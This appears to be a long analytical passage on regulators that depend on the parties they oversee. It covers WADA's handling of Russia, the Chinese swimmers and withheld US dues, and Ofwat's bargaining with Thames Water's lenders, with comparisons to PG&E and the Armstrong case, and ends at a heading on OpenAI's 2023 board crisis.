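The IOC set up WADA in 1999, a year after French police uncovered organised doping at the Tour de France. WADA's Foundation Board approves the World Anti-Doping Code, and its smaller Executive Committee approves the accompanying technical standards. The latest versions of both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *wada Approved 2027 Code and International Standards* (2026), a notice from the kickboxing federation WAKO Asia.

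WADA does little testing itself. National agencies such as the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) test athletes in their own countries, and federations test at their own competitions. Many federations pay the International Testing Agency (ITA), a Swiss foundation, to do this for them. WADA-accredited laboratories analyse the samples. The national agency or federation then decides whether to bring a case, and a tribunal hears it if the athlete objects.

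WADA can appeal against the outcome to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. It can also declare a national agency non-compliant with the Code, and the country can then lose the right to fly its flag at the Games and to host championships. Since 2018, CAS has made the final decision if the national agency disputes the penalty. These formal powers are considerable, but WADA nearly always has to use them on evidence that somebody else collected.

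### What one missing contribution costs

The Olympic movement matches government contributions to WADA dollar for dollar, so a government that withholds money can cost WADA up to twice that amount. Suppose governments owe $26 million, which makes a full budget of $52 million, about what WADA forecast for 2026. If one government withholds $4 million, the Olympic movement has to match only the remaining $22 million, and WADA gets $44 million, a loss of $8 million. If the Olympic movement paid its full $26 million anyway, WADA would lose only $4 million.

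The United States is the largest government contributor and owed $3,957,756 for 2026. Because the IOC matches government contributions, its refusal to pay could cost WADA up to $7.9 million, or 15 per cent of the budget. But when China, Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia gave extra money for research and investigations, WADA pointed out that the IOC's match doubled the amount.

In the bargaining model, L is up to twice the sum withheld, while the government that withholds it saves money. The government mainly loses its say in WADA's decisions, because under WADA's statutes, countries that do not pay lose their board and committee seats.

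WADA's two groups of funders each get half the seats on its board. In 2020, 19 members came from governments and 19 from sport, and the twelve-member Executive Committee made most of the decisions. Later reforms added some independent members. The White House drug-policy office (ONDCP) criticised the 2020 arrangement in its *Report to Congress on World Anti-Doping Agency Reform Efforts* (2020). The office pays the American dues, so it is a party to the dispute. It counted 18 of the 19 sport members in leadership posts at the IOC or its member organisations, and argued that such a bloc needs only one government vote to win. It found no roll-call vote in the minutes of 23 meetings.

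ONDCP also objected that the United States paid 14.5 per cent of government contributions but had one board seat and none on the Executive Committee. The complaint about bloc voting is reasonable, but allocating votes by contribution would make WADA more dependent on its biggest funders.

### Russia and the Moscow laboratory

From 2010 Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of the Russian anti-doping agency, repeatedly wrote to WADA about doping that his own agency was helping to hide. WADA believed it had no power to investigate inside a country, and gained that power only in 2015. By then Stepanov and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, had told their story to the German broadcaster ARD.

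WADA appointed a commission under its former president, Dick Pound, which reported in November 2015 that doping in Russian athletics was systematic. The commission also found that the director of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived, although WADA had asked the laboratory to keep them. WADA declared Russia's anti-doping agency non-compliant that month.

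Rodchenkov then fled to the United States. In May 2016 he described how laboratory staff at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi had passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall at night to security officers, who opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles so that clean urine could replace the original. The law professor Richard McLaren investigated for WADA and concluded that the wider scheme had involved or benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports. WADA's leaders urged the IOC to bar Russia from the 2016 Summer Games, but the IOC left the choice to each federation, and more than 270 Russians competed.

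McLaren had Rodchenkov's testimony and files, but proving cases against individual athletes required the laboratory's raw data and stored samples. These were in the Moscow laboratory, which Russian investigators had sealed. WADA therefore made access to them a condition of reinstating the Russian agency. It also required Russia to publicly accept McLaren's findings. Almost three years after the agency's suspension, Russia had met neither condition.

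On 20 September 2018, WADA's Executive Committee reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency anyway, by nine votes to two with one abstention. It accepted a softer admission from Russia than the one it had demanded, and gave Russia until 31 December to hand over the data. WADA's team went to Moscow in December but came back without the data because officials said the team's equipment lacked Russian certification. The team copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline, and WADA imposed no penalty for the delay.

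WADA found that someone had altered the data when it compared the version it collected in Moscow with an earlier copy of the laboratory's database, which a whistleblower had provided in 2017. Hundreds of suspicious results in the earlier copy were missing from the Moscow version. Many of the deletions dated from December 2018 and January 2019, when WADA had already reinstated the Russian anti-doping agency and was waiting for the files. Someone had also planted messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. WADA judged that the changes affected 145 of the 298 athletes it had identified as most suspicious.

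In December 2019 the Executive Committee proposed to keep Russia's flag and anthem out of major championships for four years. Norway's and Australia's representatives thought this too weak, but ONDCP notes that the committee's procedure did not let them propose an amendment. Russia disputed the penalty, and in December 2020 CAS confirmed the breach but halved the period to two years. The panel cited proportionality and a wish to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to compete clean. Russian athletes competed at the next two Olympics under the initials of their national Olympic committee.

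Russia did not need to threaten anyone, because it held the evidence and could wait. WADA depended on Russia for information rather than money, since Russia paid only about 5 per cent of government contributions in 2020, the same as France or Germany. In the model, a party that holds the proof of its own offence can keep G low for as long as it likes, and here Russia could also reduce G permanently by deleting files.

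WADA's defenders can reasonably reply that the 2018 decision was a bargain that worked. WADA received 24 terabytes of data within four months of reinstatement, after receiving none during three years of suspension. Although the files had been altered, they helped federations sanction roughly 200 athletes. The deal also brought Russia under compliance rules, introduced in April 2018, that set heavier penalties for breaking a promise. WADA based its 2019 sanction on those rules. Another explanation for the decision is that sports officials wanted a large sporting nation back, which is consistent with both votes against it coming from government representatives.

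The bargain was probably better than waiting longer. But WADA lifted the suspension before it had the data, and it could have kept it in place until its experts had checked the files. The whistleblower's copy, a partial substitute for the evidence in Moscow, then did more to expose the fraud than the deadline did.

### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In January 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic competition. The Chinese anti-doping agency concluded that they had ingested it in contaminated food from their hotel kitchen. It suspended nobody, recorded no violations and published nothing. WADA reviewed the file and chose not to appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when ARD and the *New York Times* reported them.

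The evidence again came from the country under scrutiny. Chinese security officials reported traces of the drug in the kitchen about two months after the competition, and nobody has explained how a prescription heart pill got there. Pandemic restrictions kept WADA's investigators out of the country. WADA said the science was still consistent with contamination, because the concentrations were very low, the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel, and some tested both positive and negative within a short time. Its lawyers expected to lose if it appealed.

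WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to examine its conduct. He reported in 2024 that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable, but he criticised China's anti-doping agency for breaking the rules. WADA chose him and set his questions, which limits how much his report can settle, but nothing since has shown he was wrong about favouritism. China's money is a poor explanation for WADA's decision, even counting the extra gifts, because its ordinary dues were under 3 per cent of government contributions in 2020.

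The secrecy is harder to defend. Under the Code, a positive test is normally a violation even if the athlete is blameless, and the agency has to publish it. USADA's *Facts following WADA Foundation Board meeting* compares the swimmers' case with that of Katerina Nash, a cyclist who tested positive because of medicine she was giving her dog. USADA recorded a violation and announced her name, and WADA let that decision stand. WADA could have asked CAS to order the same for the swimmers without disproving the explanation that the drug came from the hotel kitchen.

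### The withheld American dues

By 2020, American officials had begun threatening to withhold their dues, and Congress gave the White House drug-policy office authority to do so. For a while they continued to pay, but with complaints. Pells reports in *US check to WADA comes with memo* that the Biden administration once sent a final $1.3 million with a letter calling its absence from WADA's decision-making bodies a "sorry state of affairs". The United States later gained a seat on the Executive Committee.

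After the news about the swimmers, the United States stopped paying WADA. It withheld $3,624,983 for 2024 under Joe Biden, then $3,842,482 for 2025 and $3,957,756 for 2026 under Donald Trump. The total of $11.4 million is about a fifth of the $56.3 million budget that WADA's board has approved for 2027, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The United States lost its committee seat on 1 January 2025.

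A U.S. spending law signed in February 2026 set aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside auditors show that WADA's governing bodies are "operating consistent with their duties". WADA rejected this condition. eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* quotes WADA as saying that "annual contributions to WADA are not conditional".

USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, sees the U.S. government's decision to withhold money from WADA as accountability. In his *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on the U.S. Government Withholding*, he thanks the government for standing up for clean athletes and notes that Congress allowed it to withhold money if WADA did not act fairly, effectively and transparently. WADA also needs oversight, and governments have few other ways to provide it when the sports bloc can outvote them. Two administrations that agreed on little else withheld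 the money. They have asked for an audit and reforms, and have not asked WADA to be lenient with an American athlete.

WADA's president, Witold Bańka, sees interference and speaks of "politically motivated attacks" (Seppelt, Butler and Winterfeldt, 2025, *"Conspiracy theories": WADA President blasts critics*). His side has a case too, because WADA also oversees USADA, and Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics. The audit condition would in practice let one government judge whether WADA's board is doing its job, and pay accordingly. Few people in Washington would have called it accountability if Russia had withheld its dues in 2018 until auditors approved of WADA's investigators.

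Both readings can be right, since a funder can have a fair complaint and still do damage by pressing it this way. The United States seems to want mainly accountability, but any government with worse motives could follow its precedent.

WADA's cuts so far have been moderate. It ran a $3.1 million deficit in 2024. A Mile A Minute reports that it then restricted travel, moved meetings online, left some posts empty, and postponed or dropped projects. Carveth (2026) writes in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that WADA has also cut some of the research grants it planned to award in 2026. Bańka, WADA's president, said in February that the agency was "financially very stable", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*. By November, WADA's risk and audit committee ranked finances as the agency's biggest risk. The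 committee's assessment is probably more reliable, because a president who is resisting pressure has good reason to sound unworried.

Even so, WADA's 2027 budget is 8.5 per cent higher than the 2026 forecast. Governments and the Olympic movement agreed in 2025 to raise their contributions by 3 per cent a year, and some governments are giving more. For research, FrancsJeux's *Qatar provides additional funding to Lama* reports an extra $1.5 million from Qatar, and OCA's *WADA thanks Kazakhstan for additional support* (2026) mentions a contribution from Kazakhstan. These contributions are substitutes in the sense used here, but they come from other governments that WADA also oversees.

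A government can miss a payment without meaning to put pressure on WADA. Russia, which also owes money, says it has tried to pay and that a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen its 2023 contribution of about $1.27 million because of sanctions over Ukraine.

WADA has also tried to deter governments from withholding dues. One proposal would bar a government's officials from major sporting events if it deliberately withheld its dues, which could have kept an American president away from the Los Angeles Games. The Executive Committee put off a decision in March 2026. WADA says the idea is not specifically about the United States, but the San Mateo Daily Journal's *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events* dates the discussion to 2020, around the time of the first American threats to withhold dues.

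The IOC's bigger threat is to take the 2034 Winter Games away from Utah. Its contract allows this if the United States undermines WADA's authority, as the law firm Steptoe discusses in *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop*. The United States is still withholding its WADA funding, perhaps because it doubts that the IOC would give up a rich and willing host over a few million dollars a year.

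### USADA and Lance Armstrong

People often cite USADA's best-known case as an example of what an independent agency can do. In June 2012, USADA charged Lance Armstrong, the American cyclist who had won the Tour de France seven times. Armstrong sued to stop the case, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in August. He then declined to contest the charges before arbitrators, and USADA banned him for life. In October, it published sworn testimony from 26 people, including 11 former teammates. The International Cycling Union (UCI) stripped Armstrong of all seven titles, and he confessed on television in January 2013.

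Separate funding helped USADA pursue its case against Armstrong. Most of its money came from the federal government and much of the rest from the US Olympic Committee, so its funding did not depend on cycling's biggest star. The UCI had more to lose, because Armstrong's fame brought the sport sponsors and viewers, and he had donated more than $100,000 to the UCI. The federation disputed USADA's right to run the case before accepting the result.

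But government money also exposed USADA to political pressure. In July 2012 a congressman from Wisconsin, home of the company that made Armstrong's bicycles, wrote to the White House drug-policy office to question USADA's authority and its use of public funds. USADA carried on and kept its funding.

The law mattered too, mainly because Armstrong had agreed to arbitration under his sport's rules and the court held him to it. But USADA could not compel witnesses to testify. It relied on riders who had started talking after a former teammate, Floyd Landis, confessed in 2010. Several had already spoken to federal criminal investigators, and lying to them is a crime. Prosecutors closed that investigation without charges in February 2012 and did not give USADA the grand jury's evidence, so the agency interviewed the riders itself and gave those still racing shorter bans in return for telling the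 truth.

USADA opened in 2000 with much the same funding and powers it had in 2012, and Armstrong won five or six of his Tours after that without USADA bringing a case. The evidence had changed by 2012 because Armstrong could no longer keep his teammates quiet about what had happened. The Russian state, by contrast, could keep a laboratory sealed. Independent funding probably made USADA willing to bring the case, but it could win only because Armstrong did not control the evidence.

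### Limits on host countries

WADA's new rules reduce a host country's control over testing at its own Games. In June 2026, a working group recommended that an independent body plan the tests and choose which athletes to test. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) quotes Bańka's argument that this would protect events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or not". The Executive Committee approved the rules unanimously on 10 September, and the Foundation Board backed them in November. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

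At the Olympic and Paralympic Games, the host country's national anti-doping agency will have no part in planning tests or choosing which athletes to test. Its staff, and sample collectors from the host country, may not test that country's athletes unless no other arrangement is practical. The agency can still help with intelligence, education and logistics. Xinhua's *WADA proposes anti-doping rule changes for host nations at major events* (2026) describes the July draft of the rules, which also covered senior world championships in Olympic sports. Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026) reports that, after objections about cost, WADA let federations decide whether to apply the rules at their own events.

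The first Summer Games under the rules will be in Los Angeles, and the White House asked the IOC to vote against the amendments, citing expense and logistics. It also complained of secrecy. Ma and Wang (2026), in *WADA执委同意提高兴奋剂检查独立性*, report that the White House said it had learned of the amendments only in early September, as an observer at a European meeting, because WADA had told committee members to keep the text confidential. WADA had published a draft for comment in July, so the general idea was already public. But a country with a seat would have seen the final text and had a say in it, and the United States had lost its seat by withholding its dues.

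Tygart argues in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA Leaders’ Intent to Hand Anti-Doping Back to Sport at Major Events* (2026) that the rules protect sport from scrutiny. His argument has some merit, because removing the national agency leaves more of the work to whichever body the organisers hire. At the Olympics that has been the ITA, which the IOC launched with a $30 million fund after the Russian scandal. A text carried by ADAS, the Serbian anti-doping agency, presents the ITA as increasingly independent because only 9 per cent of its budget now comes from the Olympic movement's contribution. But most of the rest comes from fees paid by more than 70 international sports bodies, which could prefer a more lenient tester.

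A host agency has a more obvious conflict of interest when it tests its own country's medal contenders, so the rules are still likely to be an improvement. But they would not have prevented the fraud at Sochi, where samples were swapped in the host's laboratory after the athletes had given them.

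## Thames Water and the regulator Ofwat

A water company cannot move its pipes elsewhere, so the usual theory of utilities holds that the regulator has the stronger position. Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people in London and southern England, fitted that theory reasonably well for many years after its privatisation in 1989. The theory stopped fitting once Thames had borrowed so much that it could not maintain its pipes and sewage works without new money, which investors were free to refuse.

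### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the usual problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), mainly as it affected foreign mining and oil companies. A government that wants a mine offers a company generous terms to dig it. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership. Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain* because the original terms go out of date once the company has invested. Later economists, including Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, applied the same reasoning to utilities.

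Suppose a water network costs £50 million a year to run, and investors will build it only if they earn £60 million a year on top of that. Before construction, the regulator must promise them £110 million a year in revenue. Once the network is built, the regulator can cut that to £55 million and the water will still flow, because the revenue still covers the running costs. The cut costs the investors £55 million a year, but closing the network would cost them £60 million. In the bargaining model, S is smaller than W, so the investors' threat to close is not credible.

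Investors want protection before they put money into a water company because they can't withdraw it later. The Water Industry Act 1991 requires the environment secretary and Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, to use their powers so that companies can finance their services. This duty discourages Ofwat from driving down returns once investors have committed their money. It also gives Ofwat a legal reason to be lenient with a company that is short of money.

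The theory is about money that investors have already spent, but a water network constantly needs new money, because companies pay for treatment works at once and recover the cost from bills over decades. A healthy company can choose among many lenders, but one with too much debt cannot. If its business is worth £15 billion and it owes £20 billion, a new shareholder who puts in £1 billion gets nothing for it, because the business is then worth £16 billion, still less than it owes. The whole benefit goes to the old lenders. Outsiders will therefore stay away until the old lenders agree to write off part of the debt, so those lenders control the company's access to outsiders' money as well as their own.

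### How Thames ran short of money

Thames's shareholders, mostly pension and sovereign wealth funds, were due to put in £500 million by the end of March 2024. They refused, calling the company "uninvestable" (ShareCompare, 2025), and blamed the terms they expected Ofwat to set for 2025–30. They had already withheld this critical funding when Ofwat proposed the fine that made the case famous.

The MP Charlie Maynard told the House of Commons that the largest shareholders had written their stakes down to zero and withdrawn their directors (Hansard, *Future of Thames Water*, 2026). Thames has had no investment-grade credit rating since July 2024, although its licence requires two. Ofwat's Chris Walters wrote in a 2026 letter that the regulator had responded by placing Thames under closer monitoring, in a "turnaround oversight regime", and appointing an independent monitor.

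In early 2025 a group of Thames's existing lenders agreed to lend it £3 billion at 9.7 per cent interest. Without the loan, Thames had expected to run out of cash by mid-April, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*. The lenders, more than 100 institutions including the hedge fund Elliott Management, later formed a consortium called London & Valley Water. The American investment firm KKR was also considering investing up to £5 billion, but only if the lenders accepted less than Thames owed them.

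### The fine and the payment plan

Ofwat can fine a water company up to 10 per cent of its turnover. In August 2024 it proposed to fine Thames £104 million over its sewage works. The lenders objected before the fine was final. Henley Standard's *Creditors plea over Thames Water plan bailout* (2025) reported in March that they wanted Ofwat to defer fines as a condition of the rescue, or to accept *undertakings* instead, which are promises to spend money on fixing the problem. In May Thames's chief executive, Chris Weston, told MPs that the company's survival depended on Ofwat being lenient over fines and penalties.

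Ofwat still fined Thames £122.7 million on 28 May 2025, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. Most of this, £104.5 million, was for sewage. Ofwat's findings suggested that three quarters of Thames's storm overflows, which are meant to release untreated sewage only in heavy rain, were spilling routinely. The other £18.2 million, Ofwat's first fine over dividends, was for payments of £37.5 million in October 2023 and £131.3 million in March 2024.

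KKR withdrew six days later, on the day of a government statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025). The fine probably wasn't the reason, since £122.7 million is little next to an investment of £5 billion, and KKR had known about most of the fine for months. The reason for the withdrawal mattered less than its effect, which was to leave the lenders without a serious rival.

A week after KKR left, the lenders proposed £3 billion of new equity and asked for what they called a "regulatory reset". Sharecast News (2025) reports that they wanted weaker performance targets and warned of pollution and deteriorating assets if they did not get them. They also wanted Ofwat to forgive historic fines, according to City AM's *Thames Water lenders offer £17bn plan, push Ofwat for ‘regulatory reset’*. Morning Star's *Thames Water creditors pushing for protection from fines, reports say* cites documents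 seen by the *Financial Times* and reports that the fines they wanted removed included the new £104 million penalty.

The fine was due by 20 August. On 27 August Ofwat (2025) announced a payment plan under which Thames would pay 20 per cent, or £24.5 million, by the end of September. The remaining £98 million falls due at the earliest of these points:

- 30 days after a restructuring that improves Thames's cash position
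- 30 days after Thames leaves special administration, if it enters it
- 31 March 2030

Ofwat explained that the plan still held Thames to account but "recognises the ongoing equity raise and recapitalisation process".

The payment plan is a mild form of forbearance, because Thames still owes the whole sum. If the deferred part carries no interest and Thames pays it in March 2030, it was worth about £65 million in 2025 at the company's borrowing rate of 9.7 per cent. An innocent explanation is that Thames had very little cash and the law lets any company ask for a payment plan, but Ofwat's stated reason refers to the search for investors, and two of the three dates depend on how that search ends. The need for new money seems to have affected when Thames pays without stopping Ofwat from imposing the fine.

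The lenders were probably more worried about future fines. By Maynard's figures, Thames paid £338 million in interest in the six months to September 2025, so the record fine equals about two months of interest. Parliament's environment committee expects Thames to accrue more than £900 million in penalties over five years.

### The lenders' offers

The lenders have since raised their offer, and their position on fines has softened.

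| | June 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New equity | £3bn | £3.35bn | £3.5bn |
| New debt | £2bn | Up to £6.55bn | Up to £6.55bn |
| Debt written off | Several billion pounds | 30% of Class A, all of Class B | 40% of Class A, all of Class B |
| Fines already imposed | Lenders ask Ofwat to forgive them | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| Future fines | Lenders ask for leniency | Undertakings instead, until 2030 (reported) | £1.47bn fund to pay them (reported) |

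The rescue loan is repaid first, then Class A lenders, then Class B. By October 2025, the consortium had agreed to pay the outstanding fines. But it said Thames would not fully comply with the law until 2035–2040 at the earliest, and it planned to seek more leniency until then, The Guardian reported.

Ofwat seemed willing to give Thames Water some leniency. In spring 2026, City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Ofwat planned to accept undertakings from Thames instead of fines until 2030. Ofwat would also suspend or "significantly" modify pollution and leakage targets it had set only a year before. The Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters separately, could still have taken Thames to court. Ofwat said only that it was reviewing the plan.

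The government objected first. In a 2026 *Statement on Thames Water*, Emma Reynolds, then environment secretary, told the Commons that the offer did not go far enough to protect customers and the environment. She criticised its cost to customers, lower performance standards, and delays to investment and environmental work, but left the decision to Ofwat. Terra Daily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water* reports that the consortium replied that its plan was the fastest route to improvement and needed no public money.

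The lenders improved their terms, and on 1 December 2026 Thames's board recommended their new offer to Ofwat. The offer would provide £3.5 billion of equity and write off £6.4 billion of Class A debt and about £1 billion of Class B. Wraight (2026) reports in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* that Thames would pay no dividends until it returns to the stock market or leaves Ofwat's turnaround regime, which it expects no earlier than April 2035. The government would get a *golden share*, a special stake that carries a veto over certain decisions. According to *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026), the consortium told Reuters that this would let ministers enforce the new shareholders' promises. EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026) says the veto would cover major asset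 sales and foreign takeovers, and mentions the £1.47 billion fund for future fines.

The plan still depends on changes to Ofwat's settlement for 2025–30. Thames would spend £21.1 billion in those years, compared with the £20.5 billion that Ofwat allowed.

Ofwat said it was assessing whether the new terms addressed its concerns and the government's, and it was still reviewing them on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026). If Ofwat backs the offer, a public consultation and a court hearing come next.

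The better terms suggest that the lenders' threat to walk away was never fully credible. They already have billions tied up in Thames, so Vernon's argument applies to them too. It also explains why they want written relief from penalties before they invest. Once they have invested their £3.5 billion, with no dividends for years, Ofwat will have the stronger position again. Granting the relief, however, would harm customers and rivers.

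### Why special administration was a weak threat

Ofwat's obvious reply to the lenders would be that Thames can do without them, because customers would still get their water under *special administration*. This is a British court-ordered procedure that keeps an essential service running while an administrator restructures or sells the failed supplier. Only the environment secretary, or Ofwat with the secretary's consent, can apply to the High Court for the order (Mortimer, 2026, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links*).

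The law allows an application if the company is insolvent or has seriously breached its main duties. An application on the second ground could cite Thames's record of sewage spills, but the EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), a summary of the committee's September report, describes the rules as so vague that an application based on performance alone risks a legal battle. It concludes that insolvency "appears to be the only credible avenue". In July, the water minister, Emma Hardy, had told MPs that a case based on performance needed "a robust and compelling body of evidence", and that a failed application would waste a huge amount of taxpayers' money.

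So the threat depends on Thames being unable to pay its debts, and its lenders largely decide whether that happens. They lent it money when its cash was about to run out in April 2025. Its cash was due to run out again in October 2026, and on 30 October it got approval for a larger loan facility. Lenders holding over £12 billion of its debt have now agreed to move repayments due in 2027 to March 2028 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*). A court will consider that extension on 13 January 2027. Each step postpones the failure to pay that would most clearly let the government replace the lenders.

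This is partly the government's choice. Maynard pointed out that the legal test also covers a company that is *likely* to become unable to pay its debts, and Thames has come close to that several times. Ministers say Thames has not met the threshold. Maynard also urged them to publish the test they would apply, because lenders who believed in the threat would offer better terms. The government had not published it by July, though it has hired consultants to prepare.

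Thames owed £19.8 billion in September 2026, and the lenders' December offer would write off about £7.4 billion, leaving £12.4 billion. Maynard expects special administration to cut the debt to less than £10 billion. If so, the lenders would lose at least £2.4 billion more than under their own offer, before counting the profit they hope to make as owners. Maynard wants special administration and may be too optimistic about it, but even a smaller extra loss would give the lenders reason to compromise.

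The government would have to fund Thames during the process, though Steve Reed, Reynolds's predecessor, and Thames's adviser Teneo said it should get the money back afterwards. Ministers probably also worry about the rest of the industry, which is counting on £104 billion of private investment and might have to pay more for it if Thames's lenders lost heavily. The debt extension adds a smaller deterrent. If the state took over before a full rescue, the banks that insure Thames against financial risks such as rising interest rates would gain an extra right to cancel their contracts.

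Nobody has tried the procedure on a water company. The government has used the energy version once, for a supplier that failed in 2021.

Some of the rules for owners have also not applied to the lenders. Companies must tell Ofwat when there is a change in their *ultimate controller*, which means anyone with material influence over the business. Ofwat does not count the consortium as one because it cannot appoint directors or veto the business plan. Maynard called this ridiculous, given that the lenders had put in £3 billion and were negotiating the company's future. The committee agreed with the substance of this criticism and wants the same safeguards to apply to creditors once they are the owners in practice. Ofwat can currently fine Thames but has little power over the lenders whose money the company needs.

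### Paying managers to stay

Thames also depends on its managers, and an administrator would too. In April 2025 it set up a plan to pay senior managers to stay until at least July 2026. Downing Street objected to bosses "rewarding themselves for failure", and in May the company paused the plan. It did not make the payments due in December 2025 and June 2026.

Thames still paid out some of the money. In *Management Retention Plan*, a letter to the environment committee, Thames's chairman, Montague (2026), explains that the company paid its finance chief £1 million on 31 July 2026, a signing-on payment it had included in the retention plan. It had also reached individual settlements with 14 other managers, on legal advice that going to court would cost more. Montague adds that Thames had been unable to replace two senior finance leaders, and that a special administrator or the government would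 also have to make extra payments.

Montague had an interest in saying this, since it makes special administration look less attractive. The letter also contains evidence against Montague's case, because only two participants left during the plan even though the company missed two payments. The others may have expected to settle, or they may have been less ready to leave than Thames feared. The government could block a bonus scheme but not the managers' existing claims under employment law, and an administrator who needed the same people would face much the same problem.

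### Fines that use up the repair money

The environment committee described Thames as caught in a "doom loop". Thames pollutes, pays a fine, has less money for repairs, and pollutes again.

Ofwat bars companies from passing fines on to customers, so a fine on a healthy company should come out of shareholders' profits and lead them to press the managers to do better. Thames's shares are worthless, so there are no profits to take, and the fine has to come from the lenders or from cash that could have paid for repairs. New owners can allow for an old fine by offering less for the company, but Mitchell notes in *Thames hit with dividend and wastewater fines totalling £123m* that they would in effect be paying it.

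The Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, suggested that regulators might need to refrain from fining a failing company to help it recover. The committee rejected this because the public would see it as rewarding failure. The two bodies agree on much else, including stronger powers to direct a failing company. The commission's *Summary Report* aims to restore public confidence and attract investment, but relief from fines helps attract investment while reducing public confidence.

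The Commission is right that fining a company with no equity achieves little, but the committee is also right that owners who expect relief have less reason to avoid trouble, the problem Kornai called the soft budget constraint. One MP told the Commons in July that protecting Thames's lenders encourages other water companies to borrow more. Relief does much less harm if it comes after the old owners and lenders have taken heavy losses, because the people who caused the problem then gain little from it. Imposing those losses again requires a credible threat of special administration. In November the committee asked for this in *Reforming the water sector* (2026), preferring "the real threat of special administration" to ever larger fines.

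### PG&E in California

California faced a similar choice over PG&E, a power company that also serves about 16 million people. PG&E's equipment had started several of the state's deadliest wildfires in 2017 and 2018, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of the claims against it. In May 2020 the state's utilities commission imposed penalties of $2.137 billion:

| Part of the penalty | Amount | Outcome |
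| --- | --- | --- |
| Wildfire costs that PG&E could not recover from customers | $1.823bn | Imposed |
| Safety work at shareholders' expense | $114m | Imposed |
| Fine payable to the state | $200m | Permanently suspended |

The commission cited PG&E's bankruptcy as the reason for suspending the fine. The permanent suspension amounted to a waiver, so it went further than Ofwat's deferral, but it covered only 9 per cent of the total, while Ofwat deferred 80 per cent.

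California had two advantages. PG&E's shares still had value, so the commission could make shareholders pay without taking cash from fire victims or repair crews. American bankruptcy law also let PG&E, which had filed voluntarily, keep running while it dealt with its creditors. To join a state fund that would cover future wildfire claims, PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by 30 June 2020, and it needed the commission to approve its plan. At Thames, by contrast, the lenders have been able to move the deadlines.

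### Was Ofwat simply lax?

The main rival explanation is that Ofwat had been too soft on Thames for years, so its leniency in 2025 needs no special cause. There is plenty of evidence that Ofwat was too soft. Reynolds told MPs that Thames had underperformed for 15 years. While the Australian bank Macquarie led the owners, from 2006 to 2017, Thames's debt roughly tripled to more than £10 billion and investors took out billions in dividends. Ofwat largely treated borrowing as the company's own business. Hardy blamed budget cuts at the Environment Agency and a system that let companies monitor their own pollution. Hardy had a political interest in blaming earlier governments, but few people now defend the old system.

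In 2022, before the money ran out, Ofwat proposed to start blocking a company's dividends at a higher credit rating. Thames Water objected in its *TMS response to Ofwat consultation on Condition P modifications* (2022) that Ofwat should not rely so heavily on a rating agency to trigger "such a serious measure". Ofwat adopted the change in 2023, but it took effect only in April 2025, after Thames had lost its investment-grade ratings.

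Ofwat's treatment of other companies is a better test. When it proposed the sewage fine for Thames in August 2024, it also proposed fines of £47 million for Yorkshire Water and £17 million for Northumbrian Water. Both avoided a fine by agreeing to spend nearly as much on improvements. Thames was fined because Ofwat found its proposed package unacceptable. In July 2026, South East Water agreed to a £30.5 million package in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine, according to its *Ofwat undertakings*. Severn Trent also escaped a fine, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Ofwat News*. Ofwat normally uses such agreements, known as undertakings, so accepting one from Thames would not by itself prove that dependence had made the regulator lenient. In 2025, Ofwat was harder on Thames, whose finances were the most fragile, than on the other companies, which is the opposite of what we would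 expect if dependence had made it lenient.

Under the plan reported in spring 2026, Ofwat would have promised Thames four years without new fines in return for new investment. An ordinary undertaking settles one case after an investigation, but this promise would have come before anyone knew what Thames would do. Officials understood that this would be special treatment, because Reed, while environment secretary, had insisted that Thames face the same sewage penalties as other companies, as Hedgeweek reported.

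Some politicians suspect capture instead. The Green Party's leader, Zack Polanski, asked in November whether Labour figures' past jobs and other links with the water industry explained why the government had not sought special administration. Labour MPs denied it. Such links may have a small effect, but a government captured by the lenders would be unlikely to reject the March offer publicly.

Thames came to owe so much because Ofwat was lax, and Ofwat's dependence then limited what it could do about the debt. A tougher regulator in the 2010s could have limited Thames's borrowing at little risk to the service, because the company could still raise money easily. The government now plans to replace Ofwat with a single water regulator that has more powers. Thames owes nearly £20 billion, however, and the new regulator will still need someone to put money into the company.

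## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

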